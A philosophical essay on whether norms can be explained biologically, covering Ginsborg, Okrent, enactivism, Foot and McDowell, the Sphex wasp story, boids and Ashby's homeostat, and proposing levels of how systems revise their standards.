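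Ginsborg calls this kind of correctness primitive normativity. The girl takes 42 to be appropriate after the numbers she has said, but not because it conforms to a rule she had in mind. Similarly, a child putting green things into a box can take a green spoon to belong there before she has the concept of green.

Ginsborg explains the girl's answer in the same way she would explain a trained parrot's. Training gives each of them a response, and an inborn tendency leads them to extend it in one way and not another. If all the things used to teach a parrot the word "green" were green, opaque and inedible, it will still say "green" when it sees a green apple. Unlike the parrot, the girl takes her response to be appropriate. She takes 42 to be appropriate because her nature leads her to say it, and this attitude does not cause her to say it.

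Ginsborg considers two other descriptions of the girl. The girl may only feel pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval, or she may already grasp the rule "add 2" but be unable to put it into words. Ginsborg admits she can't definitively rule out either, but argues that both make it hard to understand how the girl learns. If the girl had to grasp the rule before she could count by twos, she could not come to grasp it by counting by twos. If she were only responding like the parrot, it would be unclear why getting better at it should bring her any closer to grasping a rule.

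This leads to a new answer to Kripke's sceptic. Kripke assumed that a person who answers 125 to 68 + 57 must show that she meant plus before she can claim that she should say 125. Ginsborg holds instead that 125 is appropriate given the person's earlier answers, whatever she meant by them, just as 42 is appropriate after 40. To mean plus is then to be disposed to give the sum and to take each answer to be appropriate in this way. The "ought" here is weak. That she ought to say 125 means that it is the correct answer, but not that she has a reason to give it, since someone may have a good reason to use a word incorrectly.

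Ginsborg's position lies between the social view and the biological ones. The girl learns from other people's example, encouragement and correction, but she does not simply treat whatever they approve as correct, since she stands by 42 when someone questions it. If Ginsborg is right, a learner can treat a step as correct without first learning a rule from her community.

The sceptic asks what makes one number fit when Wittgenstein's pupil was just as sure of another. Ginsborg replies that we would all tell a child who had counted by twos up to 40 that 42 comes next, without asking which rule she was following, and that we are entitled to do so. This is true to how people behave, but it appeals to a shared judgement, and a critic can say that people's agreement is what makes 42 fit. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* objects that there is no motive for preferring Ginsborg's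 view to those of McDowell and Barry Stroud, who hold that nothing more basic explains facts about meaning. Ginsborg's argument about learning provides one motive, although it depends on a description of the child that Ginsborg cannot prove.

Even if she is right, primitive normativity does not extend to all living things. The parrot gives the right answers without taking them to be appropriate, and there is even less reason to think that a bacterium swimming towards sugar takes its next movement to be right.

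## Whether norms of survival can explain or justify norms of social life

Unlike a bacterium, a guest can think that something is right, such as waiting for the host. If social norms depend on biological ones, we should be able to explain this difference step by step, without introducing an unexplained new kind of norm. Okrent (2018) attempts this in *Nature and Normativity*, starting with single cells and ending with people who criticize their own rules.

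### From single cells to social roles

Justin Garson reviews Okrent's book chapter by chapter. Okrent's argument begins with the disagreement between Kantians and Aristotelians. Kantians think that norms exist only for agents who acknowledge them. Okrent sides with the Aristotelians, who think that nature contains norms whether or not anyone acknowledges them, so that a heart is supposed to beat simply because it is a heart.

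Like Jonas, he starts from the fact that an organism has to keep itself going, and he concludes from this alone that there are right and wrong ways for it to act. He derives all the other norms in the book from this one. The solar system also keeps its pattern over time, so he adds the condition that an organism would, within limits, respond to different surroundings by changing its behaviour in ways that tend to keep it alive. A bacterium that swims left towards sugar would have swum right if the sugar had been there.

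Okrent uses the same condition to explain what it is to respond to a norm, which means doing something because one should do it. He thinks a creature can do this without knowing what it should do, as long as its behaviour would have changed if what it needed to do had changed. On his account, we can explain why the bacterium swims left by saying that it should. The guest does much more than this when she follows a rule, and Okrent needs several more steps to explain what she does.

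Many animals, unlike bacteria, can learn from their mistakes. They repeat what brought them food and stop doing what hurt them. But they can also learn the wrong lesson. When the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, some kept repeating a movement they happened to make just before the food arrived, such as turning in circles. An animal that can reason about means has an advantage here, because it can work out what is likely to happen before it acts. Okrent thinks we can properly attribute beliefs and desires only to animals that can reason in this way.

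Okrent uses "should" for the norms discussed so far, which concern what helps the organism itself. He keeps "ought" for the norms of social roles, tools and language, including etiquette and the standards for being a good spouse or carpenter. A starving guest should eat at once, in Okrent's sense, but she ought to wait for the host. He thinks baboons have "oughts" too, since dominant and subordinate females have different roles. On his account, social animals survive in groups, and a group survives only if its members perform their roles well. The "oughts" of social life therefore depend indirectly on survival.

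### The carpenter's new method

People have a far greater variety of roles than baboons. Okrent explains this by saying that only humans respond to "two-dimensional" norms, which specify both an end and a method. A carpenter ought to make things out of wood, and to make them the way carpenters in her community do.

Suppose a carpenter discovers a faster way to build houses, but it goes against custom. She is a better carpenter than her colleagues if judged by the goal of building houses, but a worse one if judged by the customary method. Her discovery may also cause trouble for others, such as apprentices who have spent years learning the old technique. The community has to decide whether to adopt her method, and by settling such conflicts it adapts to new conditions.

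Okrent thinks the main purpose of language is to help people change their roles in this way. He treats words as tools, each with a purpose and a proper use. In his example, someone shouts "rhino" because there is a dead rhino over the hill. The call is supposed to occur when rhinos are present, and people are supposed to use it to get others to act. It is true if there is a rhino there, because otherwise the group's trip over the hill will fail. People who can talk about a rhino they cannot see can also talk about a way of building that nobody has tried, and can ask whether the current way is any good.

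Okrent (2022), in *Practices and Practicing*, develops the idea of two dimensions by criticizing John Rawls. In 1955 Rawls defined a practice as a form of activity specified by rules that set roles, permitted moves and penalties. For Rawls, results matter when people decide whether to have the practice, but within it a person does her job by making the right moves. Okrent objects that a defence lawyer who never wins a case or gets a sentence reduced is failing at her job, however carefully she follows procedure. Good results are not sufficient either, because a surgeon who replaces a hip also has to use the instruments and techniques that surgeons accept where she works. Okrent prefers to speak of accepted techniques for reaching socially defined ends, because no one can write down complete rules for being a baker, as one can for moving a bishop.

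This improves on the view that acting correctly depends only on what other people approve of, because the carpenter can defend her method by pointing to her houses, which will stand or fall down whatever her neighbours think. But the neighbours still help decide what counts as a good house and whether building one quickly matters.

It is also unclear that explaining the norms of a social role, such as a carpenter's, requires norms of survival like those of a bacterium. *Social role normativity* (Richardson 2024) discusses Charlotte Witt's "artisanal model", which compares social roles, such as teacher and student, to crafts. On Witt's model, a role comes with skills, techniques and expertise, as carpentry does, and these explain what someone in the role ought to do. Her explanation does not mention survival, although Okrent says that his own discussion owes a great deal to her work. The link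 between survival and social norms therefore depends entirely on his claim that people's roles are norms because groups survive by them.

### Goals that multiply

Garson thinks that the argument fails much earlier, where Okrent derives norms from the way an organism adjusts its behaviour to stay alive. One problem is that a candle flame adjusts in this way too. Another is that the analysis gives an organism too many goals. On standard analyses like Okrent's, if an organism's behaviour is directed at one outcome, and that outcome always leads to another, the behaviour is directed at the second outcome as well. A mouse that is trying to eat cheese, and always defecates after eating, is therefore also trying to defecate. The list of goals has no obvious end, since the meal also makes the mouse heavier and leaves less cheese for other mice. If norms come from goals, the mouse should bring about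 each of these outcomes.

A natural reply is that a mouse given a drug that stopped it defecating would still go after the cheese, so its goal is to eat. But the same test counts against Okrent's appeal to survival. Rats readily drink water sweetened with saccharin, so they pursue sweetness even when it gives them no energy. Millikan can say that sweetness matters to rats because sweet food nourished their ancestors, but Okrent has rejected her account in favour of one based on what organisms are doing now.

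The difficulty is at least as serious for groups. A baboon troop that survives eats fruit that a neighbouring troop would have eaten. If the roles of its members are norms because they lead to the troop's survival, they should equally be norms because they lead to the neighbours' hunger. Intuitively, survival is the goal and the neighbours' hunger is a side effect, but the analysis has to explain why.

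Other philosophers have dealt with such problems by saying that a system has a goal only relative to the way people choose to study it. Garson points out that this solution would make Okrent's project circular. Scientists study organisms because of their interests and their social role, and Okrent wants to explain interests and social roles through goals. This is a serious objection to the foundation of the argument, but it does not affect the analysis of the carpenter. Garson himself likes the idea that we must understand what carpenters are before we can understand what hammers are.

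### Keeping a social identity going

Enactivists extend self-maintenance to social life in a different way. They think that things other than bodies and groups can maintain themselves, so they do not need to show that every norm helps a body or a group survive. Sepúlveda-Pedro (2020), in *Levels and Norm-Development*, describes how they apply this idea to habits. Performing a task successfully strengthens the habit used, and related habits support one another. Together these habits form what enactivists call a "sensorimotor self", which has its own norms, some of them unrelated to biological needs. The same reasoning can be applied to a social identity. A judge maintains her identity as a judge by doing what judges do, and this gives her norms that her body does not.

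Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, accepts much of enactivism but thinks that self-maintenance is too narrow a source for all norms. If an individual's basic concern is to keep herself going, it is hard to see how a norm that is not about her could motivate her. A guest who waits at the table would have to be doing so to remain a certain kind of person, when she seems to be waiting because of the other people there. Mojica also argues that the theory cannot make sense of genuine social interaction, or of habits that make no difference to who someone is, such as always folding a napkin the same way.

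Her solution is to separate the agent's point of view from the external criterion for judging what the agent does, which self-maintenance had combined. Enactivists can go on explaining the point of view in their usual way. The criterion comes from a self-maintaining system that includes the interaction and may or may not be the agent. The custom of dining together, for example, continues because people take part in it and teach it to their children. The guest sees the table from her own point of view, but the custom makes it correct for her to wait.

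This explains how a norm can apply to someone without being about her survival or her identity. It also fits skilled work. Sepúlveda-Pedro describes an expert tailor who feels dissatisfied when something is wrong with a suit and may correct it without stopping to think. The standard behind the tailor's dissatisfaction belongs to tailoring rather than to him personally.

A problem for Mojica's account is that many systems maintain themselves without setting standards for anyone. Blood feuds and price wars both keep themselves going through what the participants do, since each killing provokes another and each shop cuts its prices because the others have. But a man who refuses to avenge his brother breaks a norm of the feud, while a shopkeeper who refuses to cut her prices may lose customers but has done nothing incorrect. The difference is that people treat the man's refusal as wrong, and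 defenders of the social view would say that this normative attitude was the source of the norm all along. To avoid this conclusion, Mojica would have to show that the feud maintains itself in some special way that the price war does not, and that people's attitudes are only a result of it.

### Practices as part of the human environment

Okrent and the enactivists both start with an organism and then add a society. Joseph Rouse, whom Okrent credits with the idea of two-dimensional norms, thinks that human beings were never organisms first and members of a society later. In *Articulating the World*, Rouse (2015) treats language and science as forms of niche construction, the process by which organisms change the environment in which they and their descendants develop. The usual example is beavers, whose dams create the ponds in which their young grow up and are subject to natural selection.

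Human children grow up among people who talk, trade, teach and correct one another. These practices are as much a part of their environment as air or food, and a child who grew up without them would not develop normally. Over many generations, the practices also affected which genes spread. Rouse therefore thinks we should explain language by looking at how people take part in practices and how those practices change, whereas Millikan explains it by the biological function of representations in people's heads. Participants also disagree about what a practice is for. What is at stake in it is never completely settled, so its norms concern a future that the participants are still arguing about.

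This connects biology with social norms more closely than the trivial point that guests need working hearts. If Rouse is right, a complete description of human biology must include social practices. But this does not give Okrent the direction of dependence he needs, because human biology then depends on norms as much as norms depend on biology. Niche construction alone also cannot explain why practices have norms, since beavers build dams without holding one another to a standard. Rouse explains this by what is at stake for the participants, which includes more than their needs.

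### Norms that work against survival

In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death in support of demands that included the right to wear their own clothes. A striker who secretly ate at night would have given his body what it needed but violated the norms of the strike and cheated the other strikers.

On Okrent's account, the hunger strikers' norm against eating must somehow help a group survive. Perhaps it did, because the strike brought the republican movement new supporters. But the man who ate in secret would have been cheating even if the strike had ruined the movement. Whether he broke the norm depended on what the strikers had committed to do, and they could not know how the strike would turn out.

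Enactivists who appeal to social identity seem to do better. The strikers wanted the authorities to treat them as political prisoners, not ordinary criminals, so it is reasonable to say that they gave up their lives to maintain that identity. On Mojica's version, a striker need not be preserving himself in any sense, because the criterion for what he does can come from a larger system. It is less clear which system this is. It cannot easily be the strike, since hunger strikers want to stop as soon as they have won. It could be the republican movement or the general practice of political protest, but then a theorist can always find some larger thing that continues. The case is not a problem for Rouse, because he never claims that survival is all that can be at stake in a practice.

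A hunger strike depends on biology in one way, since creatures that did not need food could not go on one. The strike puts pressure on a government only because everyone knows that starving is bad for the striker, so the norm against eating depends on a biological need. But the norm requires the striker to sacrifice that need, and the standard for a good striker is different from the standard for a healthy body.

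Foot-binding raises a different problem, because it involved no sacrifice for a cause. It began as a fashion among the Chinese elite and lasted for about a thousand years. Families bound young girls' feet so tightly that the bones broke, leaving many women hardly able to walk. The custom continued partly because a daughter with natural feet had little chance of a good marriage, so even parents who disliked it had a reason to follow it. Chinese society survived during this time, but there is no reason to think that foot-binding helped it survive.

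Okrent could answer that groups survive because they have roles, even if some of the norms attached to those roles are useless or harmful. This is plausible, and it may explain why human beings have social norms. But it cannot explain why binding a girl's feet counted as correct, because the general benefit of having roles is compatible with any norm, including one that required unbound feet.

Some norms even work against the survival of the group that upholds them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that settled in America in the eighteenth century, required members to be celibate. They relied on converts and adopted children, and when these became scarce, the sect shrank from several thousand members to a handful. A Shaker who married and had ten children would have left more descendants than a celibate member, but she would have broken one of the sect's most important rules.

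The Shakers did preserve their identity by staying celibate, since celibacy was part of being a Shaker, but only in the sense that people who follow any norm remain people who follow it. If that is enough to maintain an identity, then every possible norm maintains one, and we learn nothing about norms from the claim that they come from self-maintenance.

The claim is informative if we can describe a group's identity without mentioning the norm, and then find that the group would lose that identity if people stopped following the norm. Lewis-Martin's firms pass this test, because a firm that stops earning money will close. But many social norms fail it. A family that stopped waiting for the host would still be a family and would still have dinner. So the appeal to a group's survival or identity is false of many norms if it is made definite, and not very informative if it is stretched to cover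 all of them. That leaves the causal claim that the human capacity for norms may well have helped our ancestors live in groups.

### Foot on good roots and good wolves

Even a complete explanation of foot-binding would not have given any mother a reason to bind her daughter's feet. Arto Laitinen points out that what a norm requires is a separate question from whether anyone has good reason to follow it. Facts about what living things need might still help answer the second question by showing which social norms are good.

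According to the primatologist Frans de Waal (2014), primates that make peace after a fight are correcting a departure from an ideal state, and recognizing this partly bridges the gap between "is" and "ought". But this peacemaking shows only that harmony is an ideal for the primates. A person who learns this can still ask whether harmony should be her ideal too, especially if her group is treating her unfairly.

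The British philosopher Philippa Foot made a more ambitious proposal in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She argued that calling a person good is the same kind of judgement as calling an oak's roots good. An oak needs deep, strong roots to stay upright and draw up water, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats its share but takes no part in the hunt is defective too. In each case, we judge the individual against a description of how members of its species live.

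Foot took the form of these descriptions from Michael Thompson, whose example is "The bobcat breeds in spring". The sentence describes the life of the species, as a field guide does. It is not about every bobcat, since some never breed, and it does not report an average. It can therefore be true even in a year when most bobcats fail to breed, and by its standard those bobcats have fallen short.

Human beings need things that oaks and wolves do not. Foot borrowed an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, who pointed out that much of human life depends on getting other people to do things without using force. Promises make this possible, but only among people who mostly keep them. Someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him therefore lacks something that human beings need, just as the idle wolf lacks something that wolves need. A good act can still harm the person who does it. Peter Geach compared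 the virtues to a bee's sting. Bees need stings even though a bee may die by stinging, and people need courage and justice even though some die because of them. Foot can therefore admire a hunger striker's courage without having to show that he is preserving anything.

Foot did not base morality on natural selection. She said that to call a trait an adaptation is to place it in the history of a species, while to speak of its function in her sense is to say what part it has in the lives of members of that species at a certain time. She had good reason to distinguish these. Suppose that the human readiness to punish selfish people spread because groups with this trait drove other groups to extinction. On a theory like Millikan's, driving out other groups might then be one of the things punishment is for, but nobody would conclude that good people should try to do it.

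But without natural selection, Foot needs another way to decide what a good human life includes. Hendley (2009) observes in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons* that Foot does not reduce living well to survival and reproduction, but is rather vague about what else it involves. Rosalind Hursthouse, who developed a similar view, suggested four ends for the more sophisticated social animals: the individual's survival, the continuance of the species, freedom from pain along with the enjoyments typical of the species, and the good functioning of the group. This list is enough to condemn foot-binding, which causes pain and disables people for no comparable benefit. It is less helpful for judging the Shakers or the hunger strikers, who gave up one of the ends for something they thought more important, because it does not rank the ends.

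### The wolf that acquires reason

John McDowell made the best-known objection to this view in his essay *Two Sorts of Naturalism*. He wrote it before Foot's book appeared, but Hendley notes that his target was essentially the position she defends there. McDowell asks us to imagine that a wolf acquires the power to reason. Until now it has joined the hunt because that is what wolves do. Now it can think of alternatives, such as lying in the grass while the pack hunts and then turning up for the meal, and it asks why it should join in.

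Foot's description of the species gives the wolf a kind of answer, that wolves need to hunt together. The wolf can agree and still see no reason to join the hunt. Suppose, for example, that a pack of six wolves shares each elk equally, and each share is worth 10 units of food. Each wolf that hunts uses effort equivalent to 2 units of food. The pack has a 50% chance of success if all six hunt and a 48% chance if one stays behind. A wolf that hunts can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 units, while one that stays behind can expect 0.48 × 10 = 4.8. If every wolf stayed behind, they would all starve, but each wolf decides only for itself, and its absence hardly affects the others.

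Foot wanted to show that the idle wolf is a bad wolf, whether or not it gets away with it. Appealing to punishment, or to the wolf's reputation in the pack, would therefore miss the point. These might make it sensible to hunt, but only out of self-interest, and the wolf would stop as soon as it could cheat without the others noticing. The wolf can accept that it is defective by the standard for wolves and still ask why it should care about that standard.

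An ordinary wolf cannot ask this question. It cannot consider Foot's standard and reject it, so the standard simply applies. For McDowell, reason informs an animal about its own nature and also lets it stand back and ask how that nature should bear on what it does. A wolf that acquires reason can revise its rules, and the facts about what wolves need become one consideration among others. It can even decide against staying alive, as the hunger strikers did.

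The same power appears at the end of Okrent's series of steps, where language allows people to criticize their norms. Okrent presents this criticism as a further way for a community to adapt. But people who can ask whether their way of building houses is good can also ask whether adapting is what matters most. If his explanation of how people came to criticize norms is correct, it also describes how they became able to question the norm he began with.

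McDowell thinks people can have good reasons to be just or kind. In *Virtue and Reason*, he contrasts a kind person with a lioness defending her cubs. We may call the lioness courageous, but she acts from instinct. The kind person notices that a situation calls for kindness, and that is her reason for acting. McDowell thinks she can notice this because her upbringing has given her what he calls a second nature. People can still criticize what they were brought up to believe, but only a piece at a time, relying on some of their values while they examine others, like sailors rebuilding their ship at sea.

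### What Foot's defenders can say

Foot would reply that when the wolf objects that justice gives it no reason to act, it assumes that a reason must appeal to what it already wants or to its own advantage. She thought this was backwards. Human beings live by acting on reasons, so there is a natural standard for doing this well, just as there is for seeing or remembering well. A person who does not count a promise as a reason is defective, like someone who does not count tomorrow's toothache as a reason to see a dentist today. If he accepts all this and still asks for a reason to be rational, he is asking for a reason where no more can be given.

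The comparison with the toothache is a good one, because it is hard to prove even to a reckless person that he should care about his own future, and we do not usually conclude that he has no reason to. But the reply changes the role that biology plays. The oak's need for water explains why its roots ought to be deep. Facts about human need are not enough to establish Foot's claim that promises give people reasons, because we must already agree that someone who ignores his promises is reasoning badly. A clever cheat will say that he is reasoning well. Chrisoula Andreou, one of the critics whom Hendley discusses, strengthens this objection. She argues that the sensible default is to regard a "mixed moral type" as naturally sound, which suggests that a person who is usually honest but occasionally cheats may be no more defective as a human being than anyone else.

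Hendley offers a more modest defence of Foot. He thinks McDowell's objection shows what we can reasonably expect from her account, but does not refute it. The account can reassure people who already recognize ethical reasons that these reasons are real, though it will not persuade the wolf. McDowell needs some reassurance of this kind. If people can only test some of their values against others, it is not clear how morality differs from a game, which they might have played differently or not at all. Hendley mentions a gap in the rules of American football that lets a player run along outside the field and come back in to make a tackle. Fans can complain that this does not fit with the rest of the game, but they cannot say that human beings need a different rule, as people can when the rules concern promises.

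He also compares moral advice with the advice not to smoke. Some smokers live long and healthy lives through luck or unusual genes, but the advice is still good because hardly anyone can know in advance that he will be one of them. Similarly, a few people may do well by cheating, although people generally do better by being honest. The comparison works for someone choosing how to bring up a child. It works less well for the wolf in the grass, which can see that the other five have already left to hunt and so doesn't have to guess its chances.

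A defender of Foot can accept this and still hold that biological needs matter to the justification of norms. People can use reason to ask whether a need should count, but that doesn't mean the answer is usually no. Pain, hunger and lameness are bad for nearly everyone, and a norm that causes them requires a good defence. Pescador Canales and Mojica offer an enactive version of this argument, in which morality arises because living beings are vulnerable to one another, so that anything people do together can change or harm them permanently. This explains why a rule about binding feet is a moral matter and a rule about folding napkins usually isn't, but it does not provide a way to weigh one harm against another, or against a cause people value.

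The end of foot-binding shows that such facts can help end a custom, but that people still have to argue from them and organize. Parents had always known that foot-binding hurt their daughters. In the late nineteenth century, reformers began to argue publicly that the custom was cruel, weakened China and embarrassed it abroad. They formed societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons was essential because it meant that a girl with natural feet could still find a husband. Within a few decades, a custom that had lasted a thousand years had almost disappeared from the cities.

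## What separates a fixed program from a mind that revises its rules

Writers often use the digger wasp as an example of an animal running a fixed program. A female of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it home as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes in alone, comes out and pulls it inside. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported moving a cricket a few inches away while the wasp was in her burrow. She came out, fetched it back to the entrance and went in alone again. Fabre repeated this forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

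*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how this observation became famous. H. G. Wells, his son, and the biologist Julian Huxley retold it in a popular book in 1931. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, retold it in a 1963 book about the brain, comparing the wasp's routine to a computer's subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in *Scientific American* and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years, partly to raise the worry that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously. Millikan also repeated it.

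Fabre's own results were mixed. The wasps he tested in one colony all behaved like the first, but those in another colony repeated the routine a few times and then dragged the cricket straight in. The next day, in a third place, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre rejected evolution and thought God had given each species its behaviour, and he treated the cleverer wasps as exceptions. Around 1900 George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment on an American wasp that hunts grasshoppers. After they had moved her prey four or five times, she pulled it straight in. The 1931 book mentions this wasp in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left her out, and the philosophers and cognitive scientists who later told the story relied on him.

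Meanwhile, biologists kept testing the routine. Wasps of one related species repeated it up to twenty times, and those of another only three or four times. In 1985 Jane Brockmann published a study of 31 wasps in which she moved each wasp's prey to as many as fifteen positions. Twelve repeated the routine all fifteen times, ten broke off and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

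There are also practical reasons for the routine. Some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey was useful because it can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in the wrong way. Keijzer suggests that people kept telling the story anyway because both sides of an old dispute could use it. Fabre used it to separate instinct from human reason, while Dennett used it to suggest that human reason might also consist of mechanisms.

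Keijzer's evidence shows that the wasp is a poor example of mindless routine, but it does not show that the wasps which broke off the routine had learned anything. A fixed program with a counter could make a wasp go in alone the first few times and then pull the prey in. The Peckhams' wasp did not get quicker with practice. On the last day of the experiment she went back inside seven times before pulling the grasshopper in, more often than on the first day. A wasp that nested on a steep slope gives better evidence of flexibility. Her caterpillar kept sliding away as she turned round, and after six failures she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front and held it with her legs while she turned.

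### The bee's dance

Whether a routine is rigid is a separate question from why each of its steps happens. A honeybee that has found nectar dances on the comb back at the hive. The angle of her dance from the vertical matches the angle between the flowers and the sun, and each run lasts longer the farther away the flowers are. In the 1950s Wilfrid Sellars argued that we cannot fully explain a single step of this dance without mentioning the whole pattern. Dances with this pattern led other bees to food, so colonies that danced this way did better, and today's bees inherited nervous systems that produce the steps. Each step happens because of the pattern, although no bee intends the pattern or has any idea of it.

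Sellars wanted to resolve a dilemma about how children learn language. If a child must obey a language's rules to learn it, she must already understand them, which requires a language. If she merely happens to conform to them, it seems to be an accident that her words make sense. A third possibility is that adults shape her speech as natural selection shaped the bees' behavior, by encouraging her when her words fit the language's pattern and discouraging her when they don't. She comes to say "green" at the right times because of that pattern, before she can think about the rule.

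This describes something between conforming to a rule and following it, and it fits the wasp's trip into her burrow as well as the bee's dance. But the comparison with children is incomplete, because the adults who train a child already know which words are correct, while natural selection works without any such knowledge. Gauker (2025) also complains that Sellars never clearly explained what the rule-governed moves in a language are, even though he used them to explain meaning.

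### Four levels

If varied behaviour does not prove that an animal has revised anything, we need to ask what its experience can change. There are four possibilities:

- *Fixed response.* Experience changes nothing about how the system responds.
- *Learning under a fixed standard.* Experience changes what the system does, but its standard of error stays the same.
- *Changing the standard.* Experience changes the standard of error too.
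- *Answering to reasons.* The system changes its standard for reasons that others can challenge, and a good challenge can reverse the change.

A thermostat set to 20 °C can illustrate all four. Suppose it turns the heating on when the room cools to 17 °C and off when the room reaches 20 °C. The radiators are still hot, so the room keeps warming to 21.5 °C. A thermostat with a fixed response will overshoot like this every evening for as long as it lasts.

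A thermostat that can learn records the highest temperature each evening and corrects the point at which it switches off:

new switch-off point = old switch-off point − ½ × (highest temperature − 20)

On the first evening the room is 1.5 °C too warm, so the switch-off point falls from 20 to 19.25. The next evening the room reaches 20.75, and the switch-off point falls to 18.875. The switch-off point eventually settles at 18.5, and the room then peaks at 20. The thermostat has changed its rule for switching off because the old rule gave bad results. But it still measures error against the 20 in its formula, which no evening's temperature can change.

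Now suppose that the thermostat also counts the evenings each week when someone opens a window while the heating is on, and lowers its target by a degree if there are more than three. After such a week, its standard has changed from 20 °C to 19 °C, so an evening that peaks at 20 °C, which used to count as a success, now counts as an error of one degree.

The windows may have been open that week because someone was painting the bedroom. A resident can point this out, but the thermostat will not respond, because the count has gone above three. A person who set the temperature by hand could change her standard in response to reasons. She could put the target back to 20, or reply that the painting was over by Tuesday. Someone could also object that open windows are a bad guide in any case, because the grandmother who feels the cold never touches them. She could respond to that criticism of how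 she chooses her standards too.

The same applies to the guest who decides that waiting for the host is a bad rule because the children go hungry. If someone tells her that the host is late because he works at a hospital, she has to consider whether her reason is still good enough. By contrast, the kidneys' response to high altitude is fixed, although Canguilhem would count it as setting a new norm.

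### Dennett's creatures

Dennett arranged animals in a similar series in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). His Darwinian creatures have behaviour fixed by their genes, and those with ill-suited behaviour die. Skinnerian creatures, named after Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures can test an action in their heads first, so that, in the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase, their hypotheses die in their stead. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, think with tools that others have made, especially words.

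The two series begin in the same place but then measure different things. Dennett ranks creatures by how efficiently they find out what to do. A Popperian creature makes fewer fatal mistakes than a Skinnerian one, but both may judge results by the same inborn preferences, so both can learn under a fixed standard. A thermostat that used a model of the house to calculate that it should switch the heating off at 18.5 °C, without first having to overheat the room, would be a very simple Popperian creature, but its target would still be 20 °C.

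Language allows people to challenge one another's standards, which is why Okrent thinks criticism of norms depends on it. But a Gregorian creature doesn't have to use language for this. A cook can follow a written recipe, and cook much better because of it, without ever asking whether the dish is worth making.

### Flocks that make exceptions

People who revise rules are also good at making exceptions to them, and the two abilities are easy to confuse. Bedau (1997), in *Emergent Models of Supple Dynamics in Life and Mind*, discusses Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of flocking birds, which Reynolds called "boids". Each boid keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, steers towards the centre of the nearby group, and avoids obstacles. No boid has any information about the flock as a whole.

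A flock of boids, or simulated birds, normally stays together. If it meets a column, it splits in two, flies past on both sides and joins up again. Bedau calls a regularity "supple" if it has exceptions of this kind, which serve the purpose behind the regularity better than sticking to it would. Boids that stayed in one group would crash into the column. Yet each boid applies the same few fixed rules throughout, without revising them. "The flock stays together" is an observer's description, not one of the rules in the program.

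Bedau contrasts this with the space battles in the *Star Wars* films, for which, he says, programmers positioned every ship in every frame. The fleets looked stiff, and adding one ship could mean moving all the others. His contrast bears on an older argument about machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the objection that no machine could behave in as many different ways as a person, and answered that this was only a complaint about machines' limited storage. Wheeler, in *Plastic Machines*, thinks this answer is too quick. He draws on Descartes, who wrote that reason is a "universal instrument" for all kinds of situation, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action. Wheeler argues that storing more rules will not make a machine respond, as people do, to whatever is relevant as one situation turns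 into another.

The boids show that a machine does not need a separate rule for each situation, since the same few rules deal with columns in any arrangement. This partly answers Descartes, but only for flying in groups. Bedau's definition of suppleness also requires that the boids split because splitting is the right thing to do, and their behavior does not show this. If a predator waited behind the column and attacked small groups, the boids would split just as before, because nothing in their rules concerns what splitting is good for. Natural selection might eventually change how real birds behave at such a place, but the boids have no history of selection.

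People make exceptions of this kind too. Bedau, in *the supple mind and its connection with life*, gives the example of someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the kitchen. He will normally go and get it, but not if the house is on fire. A diabetic guest whose blood sugar is falling may eat some bread before the host sits down. She hasn't revised the rule about waiting, and will follow it next time. Her behaviour is no more flexible than the flock's, but unlike a boid, she can explain why her case is an exception, and someone can disagree with her, perhaps because she could have drunk some juice in the kitchen instead.

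### A machine that rewires itself

Ashby, who described survival in terms of essential variables, built a machine in the late 1940s that changed its own wiring. His homeostat had four units, each with a magnet that could swing. Each magnet's position controlled the current its unit sent to the other units, and this current moved their magnets. As long as a magnet stayed near the middle, its unit's wiring stayed the same. If the magnet swung too far, a switch in the unit stepped through 25 settings, which Ashby had wired at random, until the magnet came back. The four switches together had 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations.

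Strix Research, a website that summarizes Ashby's 1952 book *Design for a Brain*, describes a trial of his homeostat with three units connected in a loop. When the operator pushed the first magnet down, the push travelled through the second and third units and came back reversed, so it cancelled itself and the loop was stable. With one link reversed by hand, a push came back in the same direction and grew until a magnet swung outside its limits and a switch on another link began to step. The switch stopped at a setting that reversed its own link, because two reversals made the loop stable again. The same site's *Ashby Design for a Brain* adds that the homeostat could adapt to constraints that Ashby had not designed into it.

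The homeostat therefore changes its responses but not its standard. Ashby set the limits on how far it could swing, and the machine changed everything else to stay within them. It searched blindly and kept no record of settings that had worked before.

Whether such a machine has learned depends partly on how long we watch it. Di Paolo (2006) points out that we can describe it either as a simple regulator that has learned by reorganizing itself when it met a new kind of disturbance, or as a more complicated regulator that handles both kinds of disturbance and has not changed. The choice depends on which quantities we treat as settings and which as variables. The thermostat's switch-off point is a setting if we watch for one evening but varies if we watch for a week. Its target of 20 °C also looks like a setting for most of the winter, until we notice that it falls when people open the windows.

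So the first three levels don't mark differences in kind, because an observer who watches long enough can describe a machine at any of them as a fixed mechanism. Someone who watches the window-counting thermostat for a whole winter, for example, can describe it as one mechanism with fixed responses to temperatures and windows. The levels are still useful because they separate machines that behave differently over the same period.

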